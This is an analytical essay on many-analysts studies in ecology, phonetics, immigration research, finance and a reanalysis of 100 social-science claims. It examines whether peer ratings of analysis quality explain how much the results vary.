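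The test is still informative, because the reviewers' scale gave low scores to analyses likely to produce unreliable estimates, and unreliable estimates should scatter more widely than reliable ones. Low-rated analyses should therefore tend to deviate more from the average, unless the average itself is far from the true value. The weak relationship between ratings and deviations counts against the idea that these ratings captured reliability, but it cannot show how often reviewers recognised a correct analysis.

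The lack of a known answer is also the main complaint in *Let's analyze how we analyze!*, a post by the ecologist Lizzie on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Lizzie, who admits she only skimmed the paper, suspects that the organisers wanted to find out which kinds of analysis are better. For that, she would want simulated data, where the researchers know the true effect because they put it there. A commenter on an earlier post, *The paradox of replication studies*, suggested simulating the bird data by generating broods from a theory of how many eggs birds should lay, adding differences between years and plots, and then sending the data to the analysts.

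Simulation would separate error from mere distance, but it would favour analysts whose assumptions matched those of the simulation, and real birds may not follow those assumptions. Another commenter on the earlier post defended the original design, arguing that the organisers "were studying ecologists, not ecology". This is a good defence of measuring how much results vary, which requires no true answer. It is a weaker defence of the ratings, because testing whether reviewers can identify better analyses requires a standard for "better".

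Gelman also noted in the earlier post that people are troubled when different analysts reach different conclusions, even though analysts' pride in their skill suggests that who does the analysis should matter. His partial answer is that much of the skill lies in choosing what to ask. The ecology study fixed the question in advance, so its reviewers had little chance to reward that skill.

Several critics thought the questions were too vague. One commenter on Lizzie's post, who works for a land management agency, added that the analysts had received definitions of the variables but nothing on the sampling design or the reasons for missing values. If that is right, reviewers may also have lacked this information when they judged whether a model suited the data.

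Gould and colleagues had already addressed vagueness in the paper. They agree that the loose fit between question and data probably caused much of the variation. They deliberately made their questions about as specific as those ecologists usually ask, and cite as an example a recent meta-analysis on whether drought stress has a negative, positive or null effect on aphids. They also doubt that narrower questions would solve the problem, because other researchers would later group the narrow answers under the same broad question.

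## The speech and immigration studies

The ecology teams received measurements that field researchers had already taken, but speech researchers often start with recordings and have to decide what to measure before they can run any statistics. In *Multidimensional signals and analytic flexibility*, Coretta, Casillas and Roettger (2023) gave the same recordings to 46 teams, with 159 analysts in total, and asked them whether speakers change their pronunciation when a phrase describes something unusual, such as a blue banana instead of a yellow one.

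### Choosing what to measure

A speaker could mark an unusual phrase in several ways, and the teams looked for different ones.

| Acoustic property | What it captures | Number of analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency | How fast the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch | 51 |
| Duration | How long a stretch of speech lasts | 41 |
| Intensity | The energy of the sound, heard as loudness | 19 |
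| Formants | Resonances of the vocal tract, which distinguish vowels | 18 |
| Several properties at once, or others | | 13 |

Teams that chose pitch still had to decide where to measure it, because pitch changes constantly as people talk. Teams used a whole word in 60 analyses and a single segment, such as one vowel, in another 60. In the rest, they used phrases, sentences or something else. Teams also had to turn "unusual" into a variable. They sorted phrases into categories in 95 analyses and used a continuous score in 36.

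Suppose people say "blue banana" more slowly than "yellow banana" but at the same pitch. A team that measures duration will find an effect and a team that measures pitch will not, even if neither makes a statistical error. The two teams have different estimands, and their results come in different units, milliseconds and hertz.

The teams differed much less in the type of statistical model they used than in the acoustic property they measured. Of the 142 analyses, 125 used linear models. Two analyses picked at random would use the same type of model about 78% of the time but measure the same acoustic property only about 25% of the time. These categories are coarse, since two linear models can include different variables. Even so, a reviewer who looked only at the statistics would miss the choice of acoustic property, one of the main ways the analyses differed.

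### Separate scores for measurement and statistics

In the speech study, peers rated the acoustic and statistical parts of each analysis separately, as well as the analysis overall. A reviewer could approve of how a team had measured speech and still object to its model. Teams' acoustic ratings ranged from 36.5 to 90, with a median of 75. Statistical ratings ranged from 22.5 to 95 and overall ratings from 20 to 91.5, both with a median of 72.5. The lowest overall rating is below every team's acoustic and statistical ratings, so the overall rating cannot have been a simple average of the other two.

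Coretta and colleagues used a Bayesian meta-analysis to relate these ratings to the teams' effects. This kind of model pools the effects and estimates a range of plausible values for how much a factor, such as the peer rating, shifts them. The researchers found little to no evidence that perceived quality, analysts' expertise or their prior beliefs explained the variation in effects.

The ratings varied enough that the absence of a clear link is informative, but a modest relationship is still possible. As a rough guide, a correlation of zero across 46 teams has a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.29. There is also little reason to expect well-rated measurements of pitch and duration to give the same effect, so reviewers could have judged both correctly without their ratings predicting the results.

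### Ranking rough descriptions

The immigration study, which produced significant results in both directions, recorded the analysts' decisions in far more detail. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received data from the International Social Survey Program, a long-running survey of political and economic attitudes, for 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. Six questions asked whether the government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and housing. The organisers also supplied two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in the population (stock) and the net change in that share (flow).

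Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. The team then designed its own test and submitted a plan before running it. The 71 teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results. Most teams ran at least 12, one for each combination of the six questions and two immigration measures.

Peer judgement played only a small part in the published analysis. After submitting their results, but before seeing anyone else's, participants received rough descriptions of the models that four or five randomly chosen teams had used, and ranked the models by how well they tested the hypothesis. Each team received six or seven rankings, which the organisers combined.

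Ranking avoids the differences in how harshly people rate that affected the ecology scores, but it shows only how the designs compare with each other. Someone who receives five poor designs must still put one of them first.

The participants also had limited information about the analyses they judged. In Breznau, Rinke and colleagues' project repository, *The Hidden Universe of Data-Analysis*, the organisers say they based the descriptions on the teams' preregistered plans and a cursory review of the designs. They call the descriptions "not a fully accurate portrayal of final research designs", partly because teams often departed from their plans. As in the first red card round, what peers judged differed slightly from the analyses that produced the effects.

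The 2022 article divides the explained variance among research design, researcher characteristics and the groups to which the organisers had randomly assigned teams for a side experiment. It gives no separate figure for the variance explained by the rankings.

### What the recorded decisions explained

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 distinct decisions across all the submitted models, such as which countries to include or how to combine the survey questions. The organisers tested whether the 107 decisions that were each made by at least three teams could explain the results. Research design explained 2.6% of the total variance in the estimates, and researcher characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. The assigned groups also made a small contribution, leaving 95.2% unexplained. The unexplained share was 82.4% for differences between teams and 80.1% for their verdicts.

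These percentages are easy to misread because the organisers could not test all 107 decisions in one regression with only 87 team-level cases. Their preferred model contained 18 variables. A choice may also matter only in combination with others. For example, dropping a country might change the estimate in one type of model but not in another.

A simulation in the same article suggests how much such combinations could matter. The organisers generated 2,304 models from known choices, and 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. If the simulated models differed only in those decisions, the other 84% must have come from interactions between them. The organisers also looked for interactions among the real teams' decisions, in about a million regressions, and found none that improved on their main models. But each regression could include at most seven pairs of decisions,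 so the search could have missed more complicated combinations.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that much of the variation was within teams. A team that ran one model on pensions and another on housing was arguably testing two hypotheses, with no reason to expect the same answer from both. He noted that Brady and Finnigan's original study had reported 174 estimates with a similarly broad range. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attributed 11.2% of the total variance to differences between teams, a share they considered substantial because it was the basis for the teams' conflicting conclusions.

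That figure also limits what a peer rating could have explained. If a team receives one score for its whole design, the score can't explain differences among that team's models. Even if the scores had predicted every team's average estimate perfectly, they would have accounted for only 11.2% of the total variance.

### Small effects and different verdicts

The teams' conclusions differed more visibly than their estimates. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. Conclusions outnumber teams because 16 teams gave separate answers for stock and flow.

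Mathur and colleagues argued that "massive variation" was the wrong description of such results, because 90% of the standardised estimates lay within 0.037 of zero. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. They also estimated that, without statistical error, 90% of the underlying effects would lie within 0.014 of zero. On this view, it is unsurprising that analysts' decisions explained so little, because there was little real variation to explain.

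The wider range is safer to rely on. Standard methods for removing statistical error treat the errors in different estimates as independent, but these teams used overlapping survey data, so their errors were probably similar. If the calculation did not allow for this, it would have removed some of the real differences between analyses along with the error. The main objection still holds with the wider range, and it also matters for peer ratings, because when most estimates are nearly the same, even an excellent reviewer has little chance to show that better designs lead to different results.

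In *Reply to Mathur et al.*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) largely accepted the criticism. They wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, but warned against automatically dismissing small effects as unimportant. They also showed how heavily the teams had relied on significance. The rate of significant results in a team's models explained 25% of the variation in conclusions, far more than any other variable.

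That still leaves most of the disagreement over conclusions unexplained. Part of it may come from the labels teams had to choose between. The organisers did not define "support" or "reject", so one team could reject the hypothesis because its results were inconclusive, while another might have rejected it only after finding strong evidence against it. Peers had ranked designs from descriptions of the models, so they did not assess whether a team's conclusion followed from its results.

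Breznau later argued, with the economist George Borjas, that some of the estimates were large after all. Their working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), reports a 10th percentile of −0.071 and a 90th percentile of 0.052. It interprets these as a fall of 7.1 percentage points and a rise of 5.2 points in the probability of supporting government provision when the foreign-born share of the population grows by ten points. But the paper defines the estimates as the effect of a one-point increase, so the changes for a ten-point increase would be ten times as large. Both percentiles are also outside the range that Mathur and colleagues report as containing 90% of the estimates, so the two papers presumably scaled or weighted the estimates differently. The working paper's example is therefore weak evidence that the effects were large.

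### Strong views and lower rankings

The same working paper and its published version, Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), use the peer rankings more than the original article did. Before analysing any data, participants said whether their country's immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. Pro-immigration teams tended to find more favourable effects, with an average estimate of 0.014, compared with −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After adjustment for the teams' disciplines, size and experience, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.085 (standard error 0.031).

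The 2022 article found no significant association between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau argue that the findings differ because the earlier regression held design decisions constant. If researchers' views influence which survey years they use, and that choice changes the estimate, then comparing only teams that made the same choice hides that influence. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups.

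The finding needs some caution. Only nine teams count as anti-immigration, and a single member with strong views was usually enough to put a team in that group. The gap grows from 0.033 to 0.085 mainly because of the adjustment for discipline. Even with all the adjustments, the regressions that included ideology explained only 6% to 7% of the variance in the estimates.

Borjas and Breznau treated the peer rankings as referee scores and found that both pro- and anti-immigration teams scored lower than moderate ones. A simple correlation could miss this pattern too, because the two lower-scoring groups leaned in opposite directions. The peers ranked the designs without knowing whose they were, so they may have noticed weaknesses more common among teams with strong views.

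In the abstract of their 2024 working paper, Borjas and Breznau claim that these lower-rated models helped produce the different effects found by teams with opposing views. They dropped that claim from the abstract of the 2026 article. They also reran their main regressions with the referee scores as weights, so that better-rated models counted for more, and the association between ideology and results remained.

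## The finance study, where higher-rated work varied less

Participants in the immigration study ranked rough descriptions of each other's models. In the finance study, outside researchers read each team's paper, scored it and wrote comments, and the teams could then revise their results. *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2023 manuscript; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) reports that estimates from higher-rated papers varied less but were not systematically higher or lower. An earlier analysis of the same ratings found only a weak link.

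### Six trends in one market

Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, supplied 720 million records of EuroStoxx 50 futures trades made from 2002 to 2018. The value of these contracts follows the share prices of large euro-area companies. The 164 teams, each with one or two members, tested six hypotheses about whether features of this market had changed over time. For each hypothesis, each team chose its own measure and estimated the average percentage change per year.

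Some hypotheses left teams little to decide. For the one about clients' share of trading volume, the records already showed which trades exchange members had made for clients. The hypothesis about market efficiency required more judgement. The organisers defined efficiency by how closely prices follow a random walk, but teams had to work out how to measure departures from one.

For client volume, the median estimate was a fall of 3.3% a year, with an interquartile range of 1.2 percentage points. For efficiency, the median was a fall of 1.1%, with an interquartile range of 6.7 points. The median standard error for efficiency was 2.5 points, equivalent to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points in a normal distribution. The nonstandard error was therefore about twice the sampling uncertainty that a typical team reported.

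A few estimates were absurd. One team reported that efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, and another that the bid-ask spread paid by clients, a cost of trading, had fallen by 6,275,383% a year.

Menkveld and colleagues used a multiverse analysis to find which analysis choices could produce so much dispersion. Two of the most influential were the statistical model and the choice between daily, monthly and yearly data. For example, suppose a measure falls from 100 to 50 one day and returns to 100 the next. The daily changes are −50% and +100%, an average of +25% a day, although the measure ends where it started. Scaled up to a year, this false growth becomes enormous, and if the measure captures inefficiency, it looks like a collapse in efficiency. Logarithmic changes avoid the problem because a halving and a doubling cancel out.

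In the multiverse analysis for efficiency, averaging percentage changes gave a median of −23,000% a year with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.56% with yearly data. The multiverse results predict individual teams' estimates poorly, so they show how numbers like these can arise but not why any particular team reported one.

### Who rated the papers

None of the 34 evaluators belonged to a team. They were more senior than the analysts. Among the evaluators, 85% had published in a leading finance or economics journal, while 31% of teams had at least one member who had done so. Each paper went to two evaluators, and each evaluator received nine or ten papers of up to five pages. The evaluators scored the analysis of each hypothesis, and the paper as a whole, from 0 (very weak) to 10 (excellent). The average paper score was 6.2, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

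Evaluators were asked to explain their scores, suggest improvements and focus on central weaknesses such as the statistical strategy, according to the instructions reproduced in Menkveld's *Internet Appendix for “Non-Standard Errors”*. They also gave separate scores for each hypothesis, which avoids a limitation of the immigration study, where one ranking covered all of a team's models.

Neither the manuscript nor the appendix reports inter-rater reliability. Menkveld and colleagues adjusted for how harshly each evaluator rated on average, but this adjustment does not show whether the two evaluators of a paper agreed on its merits.

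The evaluators also knew the teams' names and their estimates. The organisers revealed the names to encourage teams to work hard, and the estimates were in the papers. Evaluators could therefore give a low score to a paper with an implausible estimate, such as a fall in trading costs of six million per cent a year, without studying its model.

A second measure of quality is less open to this problem. Cascad, a non-profit agency that certifies scientific code, scored each team's code from 0 to 100 on how closely it reproduced the team's reported estimates. Most of the code reproduced them either almost perfectly or barely at all.

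### Measuring whether the spread narrows

An ordinary regression estimates how the average result changes with the rating, but the question here is how the spread changes. Suppose that among papers rated 4, the middle half of estimates runs from −5% to 3%, and among papers rated 8 it runs from −3% to 1%. Both groups are centred on −1%, so a regression line through the averages would be flat, even though the interquartile range halves from 8 percentage points to 4.

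Quantile regression instead fits a line to a chosen percentile. For the 75th percentile, the software places the line so that about three-quarters of the estimates lie below it at each rating. It does this by minimizing the total distance between the estimates and the line, giving distances above the line three times the weight of distances below it. A second line follows the 25th percentile. If the two lines get closer as ratings rise, the spread narrows.

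The method is also robust to extreme results. An estimate of 74,491% affects the line no more than an estimate of 50% would, as long as both lie above it.

### How much narrower the results were

Menkveld and colleagues fitted these lines to the first set of papers, written before any feedback. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each quality measure. The percentile columns are in multiples of each hypothesis's interquartile range, with standard errors in brackets. The interdecile range is the width of the middle 80% of estimates.

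| Quality measure | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Interquartile range | Interdecile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer rating | +0.230 (0.014) | −0.097 (0.011) | −33.3% | −17.9% |
| Reproducibility | +0.109 (0.014) | −0.142 (0.011) | −25.0% | −13.3% |
| Team quality | +0.004 (0.014) | +0.032 (0.012) | +2.8% | −11.9% |

Averaged over the six hypotheses, the interquartile range falls from 7.2 to 4.8 points when the peer rating rises by one standard deviation. The median barely changes, with a coefficient of −0.001.

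Two-thirds of the spread remains at that higher rating. If the narrowing continued in a straight line, papers two standard deviations above average would still have an interquartile range of about 2.5 points. Menkveld and colleagues plot the nine highest-quality papers separately but do not give a figure for their spread. In *Nonstandard Errors II*, a post on his website, Menkveld says the idea that dispersion simply comes from lower-quality estimates is only partially true.

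The researchers modelled each percentile separately and did not directly test the change in the interquartile range. Adding the 95% margins of the two percentiles gives a cautious range of 28% to 38% for peer ratings and 20% to 30% for reproducibility.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The regression gives almost the same standard error, about 0.34 points, for the baseline 25th percentile of every hypothesis. But the interquartile range was 0.8 points for the share of client orders that were market orders (orders to trade immediately) and 21.4 points for clients' trading revenue. A percentile is much harder to estimate when results are widely scattered, so the standard errors should have differed too. The calculation seems to have treated all six hypotheses as equally noisy.

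The regression also gives more weight to hypotheses with more dispersion. Trading revenue has roughly half of the weight, while the two least dispersed hypotheses together have about 5%. The one-third narrowing therefore mostly describes the questions on which teams disagreed most, and it may not apply to a concrete question such as client volume.

The link with peer ratings also weakens when the regression includes the components of team quality separately instead of as one overall measure. Those components are publications, experience, work with large data sets, seniority and team size. In Menkveld's appendix, entering them separately lowers the narrowing associated with ratings to about 22% and raises the narrowing associated with reproducibility to about 30%. Evaluators who knew the names may have given some credit for reputation, or senior teams may have written better papers.

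Teams with top publications disagreed more. An increase of one standard deviation in the publication measure went with a 26.4% wider interquartile range in their results. Menkveld and colleagues suggest that well-published researchers may be more inventive or delegate more work to assistants.

The reproducibility result makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from evaluators marking down implausible estimates, because code can reproduce an implausible estimate perfectly. But it does not show that the evaluators judged methods well. If they had only marked down implausible estimates, higher-rated work would still have varied less.

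### Why the study is cited both ways

The published abstract of *Nonstandard Errors* reports smaller dispersion for higher-rated research. Yet Aczel and colleagues, in a 2026 reanalysis of one hundred published claims, cite the same study as one in which quality ratings did not explain results. The disagreement could come from comparing different outcomes. It cannot come from comparing ratings at different stages, because the evaluators scored only the first set of papers.

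The ratings did not explain the size of the estimates, since the median estimate was practically the same at every rating. The published abstract is about the spread of the estimates.

An earlier test of the spread also supports the more sceptical description. The researchers had planned an ordinary regression on the logarithm of each estimate's squared error, which measures how far the estimate was from the centre. In that analysis, most of the links with quality, including the one with peer ratings, were not significant. Menkveld and colleagues therefore reported in a 2021 version of the paper that dispersion "co-varies only weakly" with peer rating.

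Extreme outliers are one reason for the difference. The estimate of 74,491% pulled the average for efficiency up to 446%. A team that reported −1% is 447 points from that average and a team that reported −6% is 452 points away, so their deviations are almost identical. But outliers cannot be the whole explanation, because when the researchers also ran the planned test after capping the most extreme 2.5% of estimates at each end, only reproducibility became significant.

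The researchers switched to quantile regression after feedback from the journal's referees. The new method suits the question better, but they chose it after seeing the data, so the evidence for a link between ratings and dispersion is weaker than a preregistered result would be.

Menkveld and colleagues argue that the old and new results are similar in size, but they compare them only for reproducibility. They calculate that a ten-point rise in reproducibility goes with a 1.1% narrower interquartile range, close to the 1.2% fall in standard deviation found in the original analysis. Their conversion appears to multiply by the score's standard deviation where it should divide, and dividing would make the new figure about 5.7%.

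Even if the spread of estimates really does narrow by a third with each standard deviation of rating, individual results would be hard to predict. If the estimates followed a bell curve, ratings would explain only about 15% of the variance in deviation, though that is far more than the roughly 1% in the ecology study.

### How far results converged after feedback

After the first papers, the teams had three chances to change their estimates:

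1. They received written comments from their two evaluators and could submit a revised paper.
2. They saw the five papers with the highest average scores, without the authors' names, and could revise again.
3. They submitted final estimates and no longer had to provide code that produced them.

The table gives the interquartile range for each hypothesis in percentage points.

| Trend | First papers | After written comments | After seeing the top five | Final |
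|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Bid-ask spread, all trades | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Bid-ask spread, clients | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Market orders' share of client orders | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Menkveld and colleagues measured each change relative to the hypothesis's initial dispersion, so that trading revenue would not dominate. By this measure, the average interquartile range fell from 7.2 points to 6.2, then 4.5, then 3.8, a decline of 47%. Adding the margins for the two percentiles as before gives a range of about 10% to 84% for this decline, so it is clearer that dispersion fell than by how much. The interdecile range fell by 68%, from 56.3 points to 17.9.

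Written comments seem to have mainly affected the extremes. They account for 23 of the 38 points by which the interdecile range fell, but only one of the 3.4 points for the interquartile range. The top five papers had a larger effect on the interquartile range, narrowing it by another 1.7 points. This breakdown is tentative because most of the individual steps were not statistically significant.

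### Correction or imitation?

The first revision is the best evidence that teams corrected mistakes, because they had not yet seen each other's papers. An evaluator could warn a team against averaging daily percentage changes, and the team could fix the problem without knowing anyone else's answer. But evaluators could also steer teams towards methods the evaluators preferred, which would reduce dispersion even if those methods were no better.

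Clearer reporting may have helped as well. Teams were asked to state the direction of each effect on the form for the first revision, but not on the original form. Direction was especially confusing for clients' trading revenue, which is often negative. If it goes from −1 to −2, one team might call that a decrease and another an increase, because the loss has grown. In a later questionnaire, 21% of teams chose the second convention. Some of the early convergence on this hypothesis may therefore come from teams agreeing on a sign convention. No comparison group revised its work without feedback, so the effect of extra time is also unknown.

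Imitation becomes a more plausible explanation after every team had seen the same five papers. In the final round, teams could report a result from one of these papers even if they could not produce it themselves. The organisers allowed this so that a team could adopt a method it considered better but could not program. Adopting a better method is a sensible way to learn, but it would also have spread any mistake the top papers shared.

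The estimates fit neither explanation neatly. The median for efficiency stayed between −1.0% and −1.2% throughout, so the teams converged on roughly their original median. The median for the bid-ask spread on all trades moved from about zero to −0.9%, −1.8% and finally −2.3%. The feedback changed that estimate, but nobody knows the true trend, so the shift could be an improvement or a shared error. Dispersion for client volume doubled between the first papers and the third round, which would be surprising if every team had copied the same result.

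Some of the strangest estimates also remained after feedback. The figure of −6,275,383% was still in the final round. For the bid-ask spread on all trades, the most extreme estimate went from −186,074% to about +186,075%, apparently because a team had changed only the sign.

Comparing each team's revisions with the estimates in the top five papers could help show whether teams were correcting errors or imitating those papers. A stronger test would give some teams the same five papers, chosen at random. If their results converged just as much, reading the same papers would matter more than the quality of those papers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* repeated the finance design with AI agents and found that AI peer review left dispersion almost unchanged.

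### Teams expected more agreement

The organisers also asked each team to predict the standard deviation of the first-round estimates across teams. A fifth of the teams had a chance to win $300 if one of their predictions, picked at random, was within 50% of the actual value. On average, the predictions were 71.7% too low. They were 99.5% too low for efficiency but only 9% too low for client volume, and that 9% shortfall could easily be due to chance.

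A standard deviation is hard to predict when one estimate is in the millions, and Menkveld and colleagues acknowledge that they should also have asked about the interquartile range. But even after they removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, at least three-quarters of the teams had underestimated the dispersion for five of the six hypotheses. Menkveld and colleagues suggest that this tendency may explain why researchers paid so little attention to nonstandard errors until recently.

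## The reanalysis of one hundred published claims

Each of the earlier studies used only one or two data sets, and their organisers may have picked questions that leave analysts unusually free to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 published studies, with at least five researchers reanalysing one claim from each. About three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Among those with agreed peer ratings, analyses rated medium reached it somewhat more often than analyses rated high, but this comparison uses few analyses, from only a selected part of the project.

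### From published claims to new analyses

The sample came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a project that had drawn 600 articles at random from about 30,000 in 62 journals. The articles were published between 2009 and 2018 and cover fields from criminology to marketing. The organisers took one claim from each study they used. Each claim concerned the direction of an effect, and the original authors had reported a statistically significant result for it. The organisers cut rhetorical wording, for example changing "dramatically increased" to "…increased".

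The 457 reanalysts worked alone and completed 504 reanalyses. For each one, they first analysed the data however they thought best and drew a single conclusion about the claim. Then they produced one statistical result for comparison with a particular result in the original paper, sometimes with instructions about which data to use. For example, if the original paper reported one regression with some cases excluded and one without exclusions, the organisers might choose the second and tell the reanalysts to exclude no cases. The organisers had therefore sometimes already made one or two of the analytic choices behind an effect size, but they left all the choices behind the conclusions to the reanalysts.

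### How often the reanalyses matched the original

Of the 504 reanalyses, 371 (74%) reached the original conclusion, 122 (24%) found no effect or were inconclusive, and 11 (2%) found an effect in the opposite direction.

Effect sizes matched less often. Aczel and colleagues could compare 396 reanalysis estimates with the original, and 34% were within 0.05 Cohen's *d* of it. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, 0.05 is half a mark, so a reanalysis could fall outside this range and still be close enough for most purposes. Widening the tolerance to 0.20, or two marks, raises the share only to 57%.

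The share of claims for which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion was also 34%, by coincidence. A single dissenter breaks unanimity, so unanimity becomes less likely as the number of analysts grows. A claim that 90% of analysts would confirm has a 59% chance of unanimous confirmation with five analysts but a 35% chance with ten. On 80 of the 100 claims, more than half of the reanalysts reached the original conclusion.

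The disagreements were also concentrated in some claims. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of matching the original, all five reanalysts would agree with it on only about 22% of claims. The actual share was 34%, which suggests that some claims are much more robust than others.

In this study, robustness means agreement with the published result. If all five reanalysts found no effect, the claim would count as not robust even though they agreed with each other. Deviation meant something different in the ecology study, which had no published result to match.

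The reanalyses usually found smaller effects. Leaving out values above 5, the average fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The organisers also chose only significant results, which probably contributed to the drop. Choosing this way favours analyses that happened to produce large estimates, and a fresh analysis of the same data will tend to give a smaller one.

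### What the peer evaluators judged

The evaluators were volunteers recruited through the same call as the reanalysts and received $10 per evaluation, compared with $100 for most reanalyses. They chose analyses that suited their expertise and could return one they did not feel qualified to judge. With six exceptions, nobody evaluated work on a data set they had reanalysed.

Peer reviewers had to decide whether the analyst's choices were acceptable and whether the conclusion followed from the results. "Acceptable" meant within the range of approaches the scientific community could consider appropriate for the task, so two analyses that give opposite answers can both be acceptable. This standard was less demanding than the one in the ecology study, where reviewers also had to judge reliability.

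The evaluators didn't check the code. To help them catch serious mistakes, the organisers gave them a standard description of each analysis with its sample size, test statistic, effect size and conclusion. The evaluators therefore knew the results, which creates the same risk of bias as in the finance study.

Only some of the reanalyses received a rating. The organisers report that 98.69% of evaluations followed the rule about data sets, with six exceptions, which implies about 458 evaluations in total. The 99 analyses in the published comparison each had at least two evaluations, so they account for at least 198. That leaves at most 260 for the other 405 reanalyses, so at least 145 would have had none. But this estimate is shaky, because 458 is almost exactly the number of reanalysts, and the organisers may have calculated the percentage from people instead of evaluations.

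The main article leaves the rating procedure to its supplement and does not report how often evaluators agreed. The published comparison includes only analyses whose evaluators gave the same rating, and it does not report how many were dropped because evaluators disagreed. If the share with matching ratings were known, it would still need a correction for chance. For example, if evaluators rated three-quarters of analyses high quality and the rest medium, two people assigning those labels at random in those proportions would agree 62.5% of the time.

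### Medium ratings and high ratings

The comparison uses the first task, in which reanalysts chose their own approach. A figure in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* gives percentages and group sizes, which correspond to these counts:

| Agreed rating | Same conclusion | No effect or inconclusive | Opposite effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, medium quality | 21 (84%) | 4 (16%) | 0 | 25 |
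| Acceptable, high quality | 54 (73%) | 18 (24%) | 2 (3%) | 74 |
| All reanalyses, rated or not | 371 (74%) | 122 (24%) | 11 (2%) | 504 |

The 25 and 74 are probably individual reanalyses, because the figure sorts the cases by the three possible outcomes of a single reanalysis. However, the figure's caption refers to robust "studies", a term that elsewhere in the article means claims on which every reanalyst agreed with the original.

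The medium-rated analyses matched the original more often than the high-rated ones did, by 11 percentage points. If three fewer of the 25 medium-rated analyses had matched, their share would have been 72%, slightly below that of the high-rated group. Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests because they designed the study as an exploration. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 7 points in favour of the high-rated analyses to 29 points in favour of the medium-rated ones. A small advantage for high-rated analyses is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least in this subset.

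The comparison leaves out the analyses with the worst ratings, because the figure omits any rating given to fewer than five reanalyses. Both remaining groups are acceptable by definition, so an evaluator who could reliably spot terrible analyses but could not tell good from very good would appear to have no skill in this comparison. Reanalysts also knew that they had to pass the peer evaluation to earn authorship of the article, which may have discouraged unusual methods. Requiring evaluators to agree narrows the sample further, since they may agree most easily on conventional work.

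Aczel and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be noise, or that more sophisticated analyses could vary more in their methods and results. They do not choose between the two explanations. The second is plausible because a complex model with many covariates requires many more decisions than a simple comparison of two averages, so two experts who both prefer complex models could easily get different answers.

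Testing this would require several high-rated analyses of the same claim, to see whether their results spread more widely than those of medium-rated analyses. The project has only 74 high-rated analyses for 100 claims. The comparison instead pools analyses of different claims, some of which were easier to confirm than others. For example, reanalyses of experiments matched the original conclusion 82% of the time, and those of observational studies 69%. If 60% of the medium-rated analyses but only 30% of the high-rated ones concerned experiments, the medium-rated analyses would match the original conclusion about 4 percentage points more often for that reason alone. The article does not break the ratings down by type of study.

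The two groups combined provide better evidence than the difference between them. At least two evaluators agreed that each of these 99 analyses was acceptable, and 75 of the analyses (76%) reached the original conclusion, compared with 74% of all reanalyses. Limiting the sample to approved work hardly changed the level of agreement with the original conclusions. This supports Aczel and colleagues' statement that their peer evaluation did not indicate inadequate statistical practice as the source of the variation. The support is modest because the full set of 504 includes the same 99 analyses and the evaluators could have missed errors in the code.

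The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), where one of the reanalysts works, made a stronger claim in its announcement, *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*. It attributed the differences to free choice between equally valid procedures, not to personal bias or a lack of expertise. The study cannot establish this. It measured expertise by having the reanalysts rate their own statistical skill. These ratings showed no clear relation to the results, but most reanalysts had placed themselves near the top of the scale. Aczel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the discrepancies may come from weaknesses in the reanalyses, and that the original analyses may have had weaknesses too.

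### What a sample of many claims adds

A study of one data set can show that results vary, but not whether that data set is typical. Reanalyzing 100 claims gives a rough idea of how common such variation is in published social science and allows comparisons between kinds of research. Every reanalyst confirmed the original conclusion for 17 of the 36 experimental claims (47%) and 17 of the 64 observational ones (27%). Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices because researchers control how they collect the data and have fewer variables to deal with.

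Differences between disciplines are harder to interpret. The share of claims that every reanalyst confirmed was 41% in psychology, 37% in economics and 24% in political science, but psychology supplied only 17 claims. Aczel and colleagues do not consider these differences large and think they may reflect the types of study common in each field.

The organisers excluded studies whose data they could not get, studies whose published result SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method, and articles in which no claim could be tied to a single statistical result. Each exclusion probably removed some fragile findings, so a random selection of published claims might have done worse.

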